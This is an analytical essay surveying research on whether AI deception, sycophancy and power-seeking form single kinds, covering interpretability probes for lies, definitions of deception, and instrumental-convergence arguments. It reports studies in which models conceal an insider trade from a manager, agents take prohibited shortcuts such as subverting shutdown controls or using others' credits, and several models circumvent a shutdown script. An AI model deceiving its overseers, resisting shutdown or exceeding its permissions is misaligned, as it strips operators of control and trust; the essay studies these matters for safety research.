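The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of something false. A bet on a weak hand does this, because it raises the opponent's estimate of the probability that the bettor's hand is strong from 1/2 to 2/3. But over many hands, two-thirds of bets are made on strong hands, so it is unclear what false belief the opponent holds. Fallis and Lewis find the same difficulty with mimicry in *Animal deception and the content of signals*. A receiver who learns that it faces either the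 real thing or a mimic has learned something true, so mimicry doesn't seem to meet the traditional definition of deception, even if we ignore intention.

The definitions differ most clearly on misconceptions. Thormann imagines a model that has learned from internet forums the misconception that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks whether there is one, the model says yes and links to a forum post. If the model represents the claim as true, it is passing on an error, not deceiving the user. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) likewise holds that deceiving requires privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts.

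Park and colleagues reply that their cases belong together because they create connected risks and call for similar remedies, including lie detectors that compare a model's output with what it internally represents as true. Such a detector might catch a model that repeats a myth while representing it as false, but it would miss one that represents the myth as true. Grouping the cases by risk is reasonable for a regulator concerned with false beliefs in the population, but it combines cases for which an engineer would need different remedies.

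Smith and colleagues make a similar point with three levels of deception adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively and can't stop. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would act differently with a different opponent. Smith and colleagues worry most about this last level, strategic deception, and see no reason to assume that it has much in common internally with the other two. They suggest telling the levels apart by changing the circumstances. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

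### Four mistakes about deceptive outputs

Shkolnikov applies this sort of test to language models. He defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. The objective may come from outside the system. His coin-tossing system produces a deceitful-looking report in a quarter of runs without meeting this definition. Weighting the coins could make such reports more common, but it wouldn't make the system choose them for their effect on the user.

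Shkolnikov named four ways to mistake an output for evidence of deceit and tested each on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a separate step selects one, often partly at random. He therefore measured how strongly the models favoured each answer before any token was selected.

The first mistake, "deferred commitment", is to treat a later report as proof of an earlier choice. He told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run of a given game had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When he wrote a secret choice into the prompt, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. A model that names 3 and later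 7 may therefore seem to be lying about a choice it never made.

"Selection misattribution" means treating a sampled answer as the one the model favoured. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen an equipment log and asked questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling settings allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, sometimes even though the model had favoured the true answer.

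A model that favours a falsehood may not do so because the falsehood misleads anyone. Assuming that it does is "utility misattribution". Shkolnikov tested for this with a scenario in which a trading agent has acted on an insider tip and its manager, Amy, asks about it. Amy already knows about the tip in one version but not in the other. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

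This is the most direct evidence in the study of something like strategic deception, since the models were more inclined to conceal the tip when concealment could work. But the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when concealing the tip meant answering "no", but only 8 and 1 when it meant answering "yes". A simpler explanation is that the version in which Amy knows also restates that Alpha heard about the merger early, which could itself have prompted an honest answer. A follow-up experiment on Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

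The last mistake, "emergence misattribution", is to assume that a deceptive strategy originated in the model. Shkolnikov gave the models a motive for concealment in one condition, and in another also told them to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The explicit tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This shows that giving a model a motive isn't the same as giving it a strategy, but we would expect a model that follows instructions to conceal more when told to, whatever it could have devised alone. Shkolnikov doesn't conclude that models can't invent deceptive strategies, and notes that they may have learned them in pretraining.

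Where a strategy came from matters for whether the model has goals of its own, but less for whether the behaviour is deception, because a poker player who learned to bluff from a book is still bluffing.

The prompt casts the model as Alpha, so the intention to deceive may belong only to the character. Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind?*, distinguish several versions of this idea. In one, a model has no beliefs or intentions and merely simulates characters who have them. In another, internal representations of a character drive the output, and the model may or may not also have mental states of its own. They warn that role-play is hard to distinguish from intentional behaviour, partly because it is often unclear what these views predict. Park and colleagues think the risk is much the same either way, since a model that adopts a deceptive role can still mislead people. But the difference matters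 to whether deception is a single kind, because a state that produces Alpha's denial may not operate when the model isn't playing Alpha.

### Is there anything in the algorithm to find?

Even a good definition of strategic deception might not match anything simple inside a model. Calling a model deceptive describes it at the intentional level, in terms of what it believes and wants. Interpretability researchers mostly work at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps of the computation. A detector that reads a model's internal states needs some connection between the two levels.

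Deception would be easiest to treat as one kind of behaviour if a single variable were active when the model is deceiving and inactive when it isn't. Researchers have linked refusal to a direction in the model, which is often cited as a candidate for such a variable. But deception could be built from simpler abilities, such as modelling the listener, keeping track of a goal and hiding one's reasoning, each with its own internal basis. A model could also store one fact in several ways and use different ones depending on how a question is worded.

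Or the state might not be located in any one part. A chess program that searches through possible moves can be said to know that one move is better than another, but this knowledge may consist in how the whole search runs, with no stored fact that an observer could read in advance. Looking for the part that contains it would be like touring a university's libraries and laboratories and then asking where the university is, which was the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a category mistake.

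One objection is that this standard is too high. Interpretability tools can sometimes detect that a model's output contradicts what it represents as true, and researchers can make progress on particular states without a general theory of how the levels connect. Even learning that a state depends on one half of a network would be better than knowing nothing.

Defenders of the argument accept that some intentional states may have simple counterparts inside a model, and that a probe trained on labelled examples may not need a full theory. But they reject the assumption that every state relevant to safety will have such a counterpart. Finding where a model stores the fact that Paris is in France doesn't show that researchers can find its opinion that a particular safeguard is adequate. Defenders add that a speaker can deceive without having any belief about the matter, for example by saying whatever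 the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe although he has no opinion about its safety.

The objection seems right about research strategy, since looking for simple counterparts takes little effort and sometimes works. But the defenders seem right that a failed search would not rule out the category. Even if researchers found no direction for deception, models could still deceive strategically, and the category might then be real at the intentional level without being visible at the algorithmic one.

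### Broad and narrow definitions

How likely deception is to be a natural kind depends greatly on how it is defined. Under the risk-oriented definition, a single mechanism is very unlikely to explain the category, because the category includes both falsehoods that a model represents as false and falsehoods that it represents as true. The category could still help predict effects on people, such as a loss of trust in chatbots.

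Behaviours that meet the functional definition of deception share a type of history. This supports some predictions, for example that a trick which no longer fools anyone will tend to disappear if selection or training continues. It supports few predictions about mechanism, since a firefly's flash and a robot hand's position have almost nothing in common physically. Whether a shared function is enough to make a kind is a separate dispute.

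Thormann's definition is the most likely to pick out behaviour with a common mechanism, because it requires states that represent the truth and states that represent what the listener will believe, and it requires both to affect behaviour. But it may apply to few or no current models. Thormann finds that experiments don't yet show that such states drive models' deceptive outputs in the required way. The narrower definition also excludes some dangerous behaviour, such as a model misleading voters without having these states.

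A narrow definition can't by itself make deception a natural kind. If we define strategic deception as sensitive to what the listener knows, we learn nothing new by finding that sensitivity in every case. The category becomes projectible only if its members also share something the definition didn't require. For example, a state found in a model when it hides a trade from its manager might also be active when it deliberately underperforms on a safety test.

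## Do different forms of lying, deception and sycophancy share an internal representation?

If every lie involves the same internal state, a probe trained on one kind of lie should detect the others, as long as it has learned that state and not a quirk of its training examples. Several teams tested this in 2025 and 2026. Their conclusions sound incompatible, but their measurements differ much less. Some recommend separate detectors for different types of deception, while one researcher describes a "partly universal" geometry of deception across models and languages.

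### Sixteen types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues, whose generic probe did badly on MASK, asked whether a probe aimed at the right type of deception would do better. They took 16 types from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies, forgeries and partial truths, and had an AI model write a pair of honest and dishonest instructions for each. They used each pair to build one probe for Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies.

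The generic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using samples held out from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The largest gain was on the MASK questions, where a probe built from instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697, up from 0.374.

The figure of 0.797 is inflated because the researchers picked those probes after seeing the scores. If all 16 probes had a true score of 0.70 and chance moved each measured score by about 0.03, the highest of the 16 would still average about 0.75. But when the researchers split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the best probe does differ between datasets.

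The researchers generated new examples of all 16 types of deception to test whether the winning probes won because they matched the type. The probe built for a given type ranked in the top three on that type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe in 12. Many probes did well on evasions, hoaxes and forgeries whatever type they were built for, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of a shared signal of deceptive intent. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so those six were measuring nearly the same thing. The 16 types fell into four groups, one of which contained only counterfeiting.

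Natarajan and colleagues also infer that their probes detect intent rather than content, because the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes and the choice of facts only 2.5%. This inference seems premature, because changing the instructions changes what each probe learns to tell apart, whether or not the difference is one of intent. The generic probe also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

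### General and specific directions for truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) began with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

Existing probes did not work on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55. In this test, the model answered science and mathematics questions, then answered them again for a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. Switching from its own answer to the user's counted as a lie. The probes did equally badly on a test in which the model was told to be dishonest and its true statements counted as the lies, although it is debatable whether those are lies. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did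 about as well on each as the best individual probe.

Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions ranging from general to domain-specific. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until little common information remained. The first general direction had an accuracy of 85% to 100%, depending on the dataset. They then found directions for single domains, which worked on their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere. When they erased the information about one kind of truth, probes for another kind kept working on some domains and failed on others, so some directions are shared by only a few domains.

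Even probes for factual truth do not always generalize. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The model evidently represented something about the truth of the longer statements that the first probe missed. Generalization also depends on the layer. In some early layers, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, but by the middle layers such probes ranked them correctly. A probe that fails to generalize at one layer may therefore succeed at another.

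### A better measure of similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity was a mediocre guide to which probes would transfer in the study by Ying and colleagues, explaining 56% of the variation. A reweighted version explained 98%. For two probe directions $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma\, b}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This records how much each component varies and which components vary together. The formula gives little weight to components that hardly vary, since they can't affect how a probe ranks the examples.

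Take two made-up probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that they are nearly opposites. But suppose the first component of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. The reweighted cosine is then

$$\frac{100 \times 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 \times (-3)}{100 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 3^2} = \frac{91}{109} \approx 0.83$$

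In practice both probes rank examples mainly by the first component, so they usually agree.

The formula's numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores on the test data. This makes the near-perfect fit less surprising than it looks, because if one probe classifies the test set well, another probe whose scores correlate with it will do well too. It is still useful to know that two directions can have a low or even negative ordinary cosine and classify examples in nearly the same way.

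Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with base models, which have not been through post-training. Using a slightly different set of truth types, they found that probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though post-training could also have caused the two changes separately. Either way, how similarly a model represents two sorts of lie seems to depend partly on its training.

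### Does joint training find something shared?

The jointly trained probe's success is weaker evidence for a shared representation than it first appears, because a direction that detects several kinds of lie can be a sum of directions specific to each kind. Suppose factual lies raise one component of the activation by 1, and sycophantic lies raise a different component by 1. The two kinds of lie share no component, but the direction (1, 1) still scores every lie above the matching honest answer.

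Ying and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results from steering Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio itself by about 1.05 and 0.93. The test also favours directions derived from factual statements, and the sycophancy-specific direction did even worse than the general one. The result therefore doesn't show that domain-specific directions are generally better for steering.

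Training a probe on several sorts of lie and testing it on a sort left out of the training data is more informative. In the made-up case above, adding more unrelated lies to the training data would not help with a new sort. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports this test on Llama 3.3 70B, using pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and five datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by open models. Probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all the datasets except the one being tested averaged 0.850. This is better evidence that different lies share something, although the datasets could also share features that have nothing to do with lying.

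Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found no such benefit from variety. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture, mainly with Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The best training set depended on the test and the layer, and the mixture was never the best. This is compatible with the result from Ying and colleagues, who trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on. But it is evidence against the idea that a probe trained on a varied enough collection of lies will automatically learn what they have in common.

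### Lies and honest answers in the same words

Moustafa and colleagues tested their probes on a dataset in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Most of the probes scored 0.12 to 0.16, far worse than guessing, but one trained on part of that dataset scored about 0.95 on the rest. The researchers conclude that the model represents a false denial in the opposite way to a fabrication.

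The data of Al Zami and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. In Llama's version of this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking only whether a reply denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scored these denials as honest would therefore have an AUROC of 1 − 0.916 = 0.084 without representing deception.

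To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." They first tried directions built by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. One of these had ranked lies well across the whole benchmark, but on this comparison the main ones scored about 0.72, within the range of random directions.

They then built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, writing the same denial into the model's reply after each. It scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the random range. It was narrowly above the random range on Qwen but not on Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies. The answerable and unanswerable questions differed in topic, which could account for part of the signal.

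In a false denial, a model knows the answer but contradicts it. Knowing the answer is not deceptive on its own, since the model also knows it when it answers honestly. Lies might therefore form a real category, defined by the relation between what a model represents and what it says, even if no single direction is active in all lies and only in lies.

### Lies with and without instructions

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed deception, where the prompt told Llama 3.1 70B to fabricate or omit information, with spontaneous deception, where the prompt only gave it an incentive to do so. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against 0.011 by chance. Each setting had its own honest replies for comparison, so a shared comparison set can't explain the overlap.

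A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 at best on spontaneous deception. Transfer was much worse when the task was to classify replies as fabrications, omissions or honest. A probe trained on instructed deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. It classified nearly all the honest replies correctly, so it missed deception more often than it raised false alarms.

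Steering also transferred from instructed to spontaneous omission. On prompts that gave an incentive but no instruction, an AI judge rated the model's omissions at 49.7 out of 100 on average. Subtracting the direction for instructed omission cut this to 17.4, almost as low as the 14.0 that Luikham got with the direction for spontaneous omission. Luikham took both directions from the last token of the prompt, where their cosine similarity was only 0.008 at the layer reported. Two nearly unrelated directions would have almost the same effect if both fed a common later process. But Luikham steered at earlier layers, where the directions may have been more alike. Some of the effect may also come from disruption, since subtracting random directions turned 35% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 97% for the instructed direction.

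### Two sorts of sycophancy

Sycophancy looks easier to split than lying does. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied agreement with a user's false claim (such as that 18 − 12 is 5), agreement with a true claim, and effusive praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

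In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for the two sorts of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise kept a cosine below 0.2 with both. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed neither of the other two behaviours by more than 1.0. Results in two smaller models were similar, though the behaviours were less separable in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering that changed praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9.

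The separation of praise from agreement is convincing but not very surprising. The researchers produced the praise examples by adding compliments to answers, and a model can compliment someone without changing its answer to an arithmetic question. Still, the separation is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism that produces both behaviours. Earlier teams had steered "sycophancy" with one direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this worked because an average over mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture.

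The separation of sycophantic from genuine agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose the model has one component for agreeing with the user and another for giving a false answer, and neither is specific to sycophancy. Sycophantic agreement is then the direction (1, 1), and genuine agreement is (1, −1). Their cosine is 0 although they share the whole agreement component. Steering along (1, 1) would also look selective:

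| User's claim | Effect of pushing towards agreement | Effect of pushing towards a false answer | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | More agreement | More agreement | Much more agreement |
| True | More agreement | Less agreement | Little change |

This is roughly what Vennemeyer and colleagues observed. Their results rule out the view that sycophancy is just too much agreement, but sycophantic agreement could still be built from general-purpose parts, as constructionists say fear is.

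Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophantic agreement by whether it appeared to come from warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. They had Gemma 2 9B play a character with each motive in 948 situations involving social pressure. An AI judge that saw only the replies picked the correct one of five conditions 57.8% of the time, and often confused warmth with fear of conflict. A linear classifier on the activations separated the motives perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer they examined.

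Perfect separation proves little here, because the prompt described the character and the activations could just reflect that description. Another test used situations that suggested a motive without assigning a character, and the classifier was still right 96.7% of the time. But those situations also differ in wording, which the classifier could be detecting instead of the motive.

Jain and colleagues' other results suggest that the three modes are variants of one process. The modes shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in weaker ones. They also relied on largely the same attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. Of 96 heads, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two modes, and none mattered specially for either of the others. Removing the directions associated with a mode changed the model's output by less than 7%. Their description,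 "not monolithic", is fair, but their evidence doesn't support three separate mechanisms.

### Shared machinery for lying and sycophancy

The best evidence connecting sycophancy with lying also comes from attention heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks every head in seven models by how strongly it contributes when the model agrees with a false claim, and again when the model follows an instruction to lie. The two rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.93. In Qwen3 8B, they shared 25 of their top 34 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. In Gemma 2 9B, they shared 7 of their top 26, about seven times the number expected by chance.

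Lying and sycophantic agreement can share heads even though truth probes fail on sycophantic lies, because the same heads can write different information into the activations in different situations. It is less clear that the shared heads have anything to do with deception, since the same set also emerges when a model judges whether a statement is true or false, which involves no lie. This suggests that lying and sycophantic agreement both use the model's ordinary mechanisms for checking facts. Some heads may also contribute strongly to almost any task, so the overlap with an unrelated task would be a useful baseline.

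Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, makes the boldest case for a signature of deception itself. The idea is that a model which knows the truth and says something else has competing information in its activations. Nyoma measures this with "residual rank", which takes the activations for a whole prompt and asks how much remains after removing the eight strongest patterns:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \dots}$$

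Here each $\sigma$ is the strength of one pattern, from strongest to weakest. If eight patterns account for everything, the residual rank is 0.

The study usefully controls for wrong answers. Nyoma trained one small GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another to give only wrong answers. The first had a residual rank of 0.165 when it lied and 0.076 when it was honest. The second, which was never trained on the correct answers, scored 0.077 while giving the same wrong answers. However, only the lying prompts contained the trigger word, which could itself have raised the first model's score when it lied.

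In three larger models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on every fact tested. This also held when Nyoma asked two of the models to win a bluffing game and left them to invent the lie, and when Nyoma padded the smallest model's honest prompts to the same length as its lying prompts.

Nyoma also trained linear probes. A probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history perfectly, but all the lying prompts used the same role-play template. A harder test changed both the model and how the lie was elicited. To compare models with different activations, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The mean AUROC was 0.821, well above chance. Both formats still told the model to mislead someone, so a probe could have detected the instruction rather than the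 lie. When Nyoma matched prompt lengths in the test that changed only the model, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held up, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

Adding Nyoma's deception direction to an honest model never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a lying model never made it tell the truth. Luikham did change deception by steering, but in a much larger model and with a less strict measure of success. *Rift* shows that instructed lies look alike internally in several small models, but it gives little reason to think that the direction causes them.

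### One kind, several kinds or a graded family?

Probes often transfer only partially from one type of lie to another, and sometimes transfer better one way than the reverse. Some pairs of lie types also share directions in activation space that a third type lacks. These results don't fit a single tight kind, where probes would transfer almost everywhere, or several separate kinds, where they would transfer only within each.

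Lying, deception and sycophancy are better described as sharing an internal representation to different degrees. Falsehoods about simple facts have similar representations, and spontaneous and instructed deception overlap substantially. Sycophantic agreement is less similar but uses some of the same attention heads, and praise is less similar still. A compliment need not contradict anything the model represents as true, so there is a stronger case for splitting "sycophancy" into separate categories than for splitting "lying".

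As with sub-kinds of emotion, though, the idea is useful only if researchers can predict how well a probe will transfer to a new type of lie. They can't use the reweighted cosine for this, because calculating it requires a working probe for the new type.

The elements that different lies share may also not be specific to lying. The best-supported ones are a representation of whether something is true, a record of whether the model knows the answer, and a response to instructions or roles that call for dishonesty. Honest models need the first two all the time, and a model helping a novelist write fiction needs the third. On this evidence, "a statement that contradicts what the model represents as true" is a reasonable candidate for a functional kind, but no study has isolated an internal state that occurs in all deception and only in deception.

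The insider-tip scenario that Shkolnikov used could help in the search for a shared representation. If changing what the manager knows moved the activations along one direction, and that direction also responded to what the listener knew in very different kinds of lies, the direction would be hard to explain as just a representation of truth or a response to an instruction.

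## Is power-seeking one kind of behaviour or a mixed family?

Researchers use "power-seeking" for behaviours that look quite different. An AI system might avoid shutdown, acquire money, access or computing resources, gain influence over people, or keep its options open. The list in *Institutional AI* (2026) also includes hacking and deception. If deception counts as a form of power-seeking, the two categories overlap by definition, whatever happens inside a model.

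Researchers also draw the boundary in different places. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulates communities of AI agents that can attack each other and take over factories. It counts an attack as power-seeking if the attacker already has enough resources, and as self-preservation if the attacker needs them to survive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) instead group together resource acquisition, self-preservation and resistance to interference, because all three help an agent achieve almost any objective. But when they assessed 19 studies, they rated properties such as self-preservation and autonomous replication separately and did not model how they combine. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", but autonomous replication only "speculative".

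### A formal definition of power

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means serve almost any end. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to prove a theorem could both benefit from more computing power, and neither can do anything once someone switches it off.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, made part of this idea precise. In their model, an agent moves between states, and a reward function gives each state a number. Each reward function represents a possible goal. The power of a state is, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

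$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward an agent would collect from state $s$ by following the best possible plan for goal $R$. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives less weight to later rewards. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ means the average over goals. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total to the scale of a single reward.

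Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. From one state, the agent can only move to a single final state and stay there. If the reward there is $r$, it collects $\gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, which the fraction converts back to $r$. The average of $r$ is 1/2, so the first state has a power of 1/2. From another state, the agent can move in one step to any of three final states, and will choose the best. The chance that all three rewards are below $x$ is $x^3$, so the average of the highest is

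$$\int_0^1 (1-x^3)\,dx = \frac{3}{4}$$

The second state therefore has more power, although we know nothing about what the agent wants.

Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, having more options is better for most goals. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in any of four final states, one of which is shutdown. If the four states have different rewards, shutdown is best in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. In the other three-quarters, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, even if they have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

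This gives avoiding shutdown and keeping options open a common basis, but doesn't yet cover the other components. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they acknowledge that they don't formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone. Their definition of power-seeking also includes harmless behaviour, such as not breaking a vase. They say an optimal robot crossing a room will tend not to break the vase straight away, because that would reduce the robot's options.

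### From avoiding shutdown to gaining control

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such results don't establish that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, and it might pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower anyone. Money would help most people with many of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other things.

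Thorstad points out that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, and that it takes a further argument to show that agents would accumulate resources. An agent might take resources so that nobody can use them to shut it down. But an agent can value options without preserving them at any cost. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humans could even remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

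Thorstad also questions the practice of counting states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. The obvious reply is that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but notes that it undermines the original argument, which also relied on counting states regardless of how much they differ.

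This is a strong objection to using the theorem to estimate how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown. Most ways of rearranging a decent person's values would favour crime, but we can infer little from that about what the person will do. Training likewise makes some goals much more likely than others. The objection doesn't show that trained systems will accept shutdown, and it leaves open how much we can infer from one component of power-seeking about another. An agent that resists shutdown only until it finishes a calculation, for instance, may have no use for money or influence.

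### A shared reason and a shared mechanism

Even if the same reason favoured all forms of power-seeking, different mechanisms could produce them, just as bats and insects fly with differently built wings. One model might work out during each task that staying switched on would help it finish. Another might have acquired a general tendency to keep itself running. Both would resist shutdown during a task, but we would expect only the second to resist once the task is over.

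A third possibility is that a model acts to protect others rather than its own power. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up a human instinct to protect others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Classifying these cases by behaviour alone would group them with self-preservation, although the cause may be closer to kindness.

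### What agents do when a shortcut would help

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested several forms of power-seeking in one experiment. They gave AI agents seven office-style computing tasks, each with an authorised procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. Each task had eight versions, and they ran ten models three times on each version, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

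| Task | Shortcut | Closest component | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cloud services running on a short budget | Take another team's credits without approval | Resources | 73 of 720 across these three tasks |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls | Resisting interruption | |
| Finish an analysis before its machine goes offline | Subvert the shutdown controls or forge the submission | Avoiding shutdown | |
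| Get a ledger through an audit | Draw on a restricted reserve | Resources | 13 of 960 across these four tasks |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use someone else's more privileged account | Access | |
| Save a training run from termination | Disable the cost or shutdown controls | Avoiding shutdown | |
| Resolve support tickets | Leave hidden notes for later sessions | Continuity | |

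Taking resources and interfering with shutdown, two of the usual components of power-seeking, both appear among the three tasks with the most shortcuts and among the four with the fewest. Knowing which component a behaviour belongs to would therefore have helped little in predicting how often it occurred. The details of a task, such as whether a transfer tool was readily available, may have mattered more. None of the tasks tested whether agents try to gain influence over people.

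Agents used the shortcut much more often when they needed it. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the authorised route, use of the shortcut rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. In versions where the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and in fewer than 1% if it wasn't. But telling them the stakes were critical did not change the rate.

This is good evidence that usefulness is a common reason for these behaviours, but each shortcut was useful for only one assigned task. Instrumental convergence is about means that help with many different goals, and the experiment didn't vary the agents' goals in a way that would test this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use their label for a type of action, not for its cause, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later review confirmed as shortcuts taken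 to complete the task, the agent had tried the authorised route first.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

The best-known evidence of power-seeking in language models comes from experiments on shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems to solve. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

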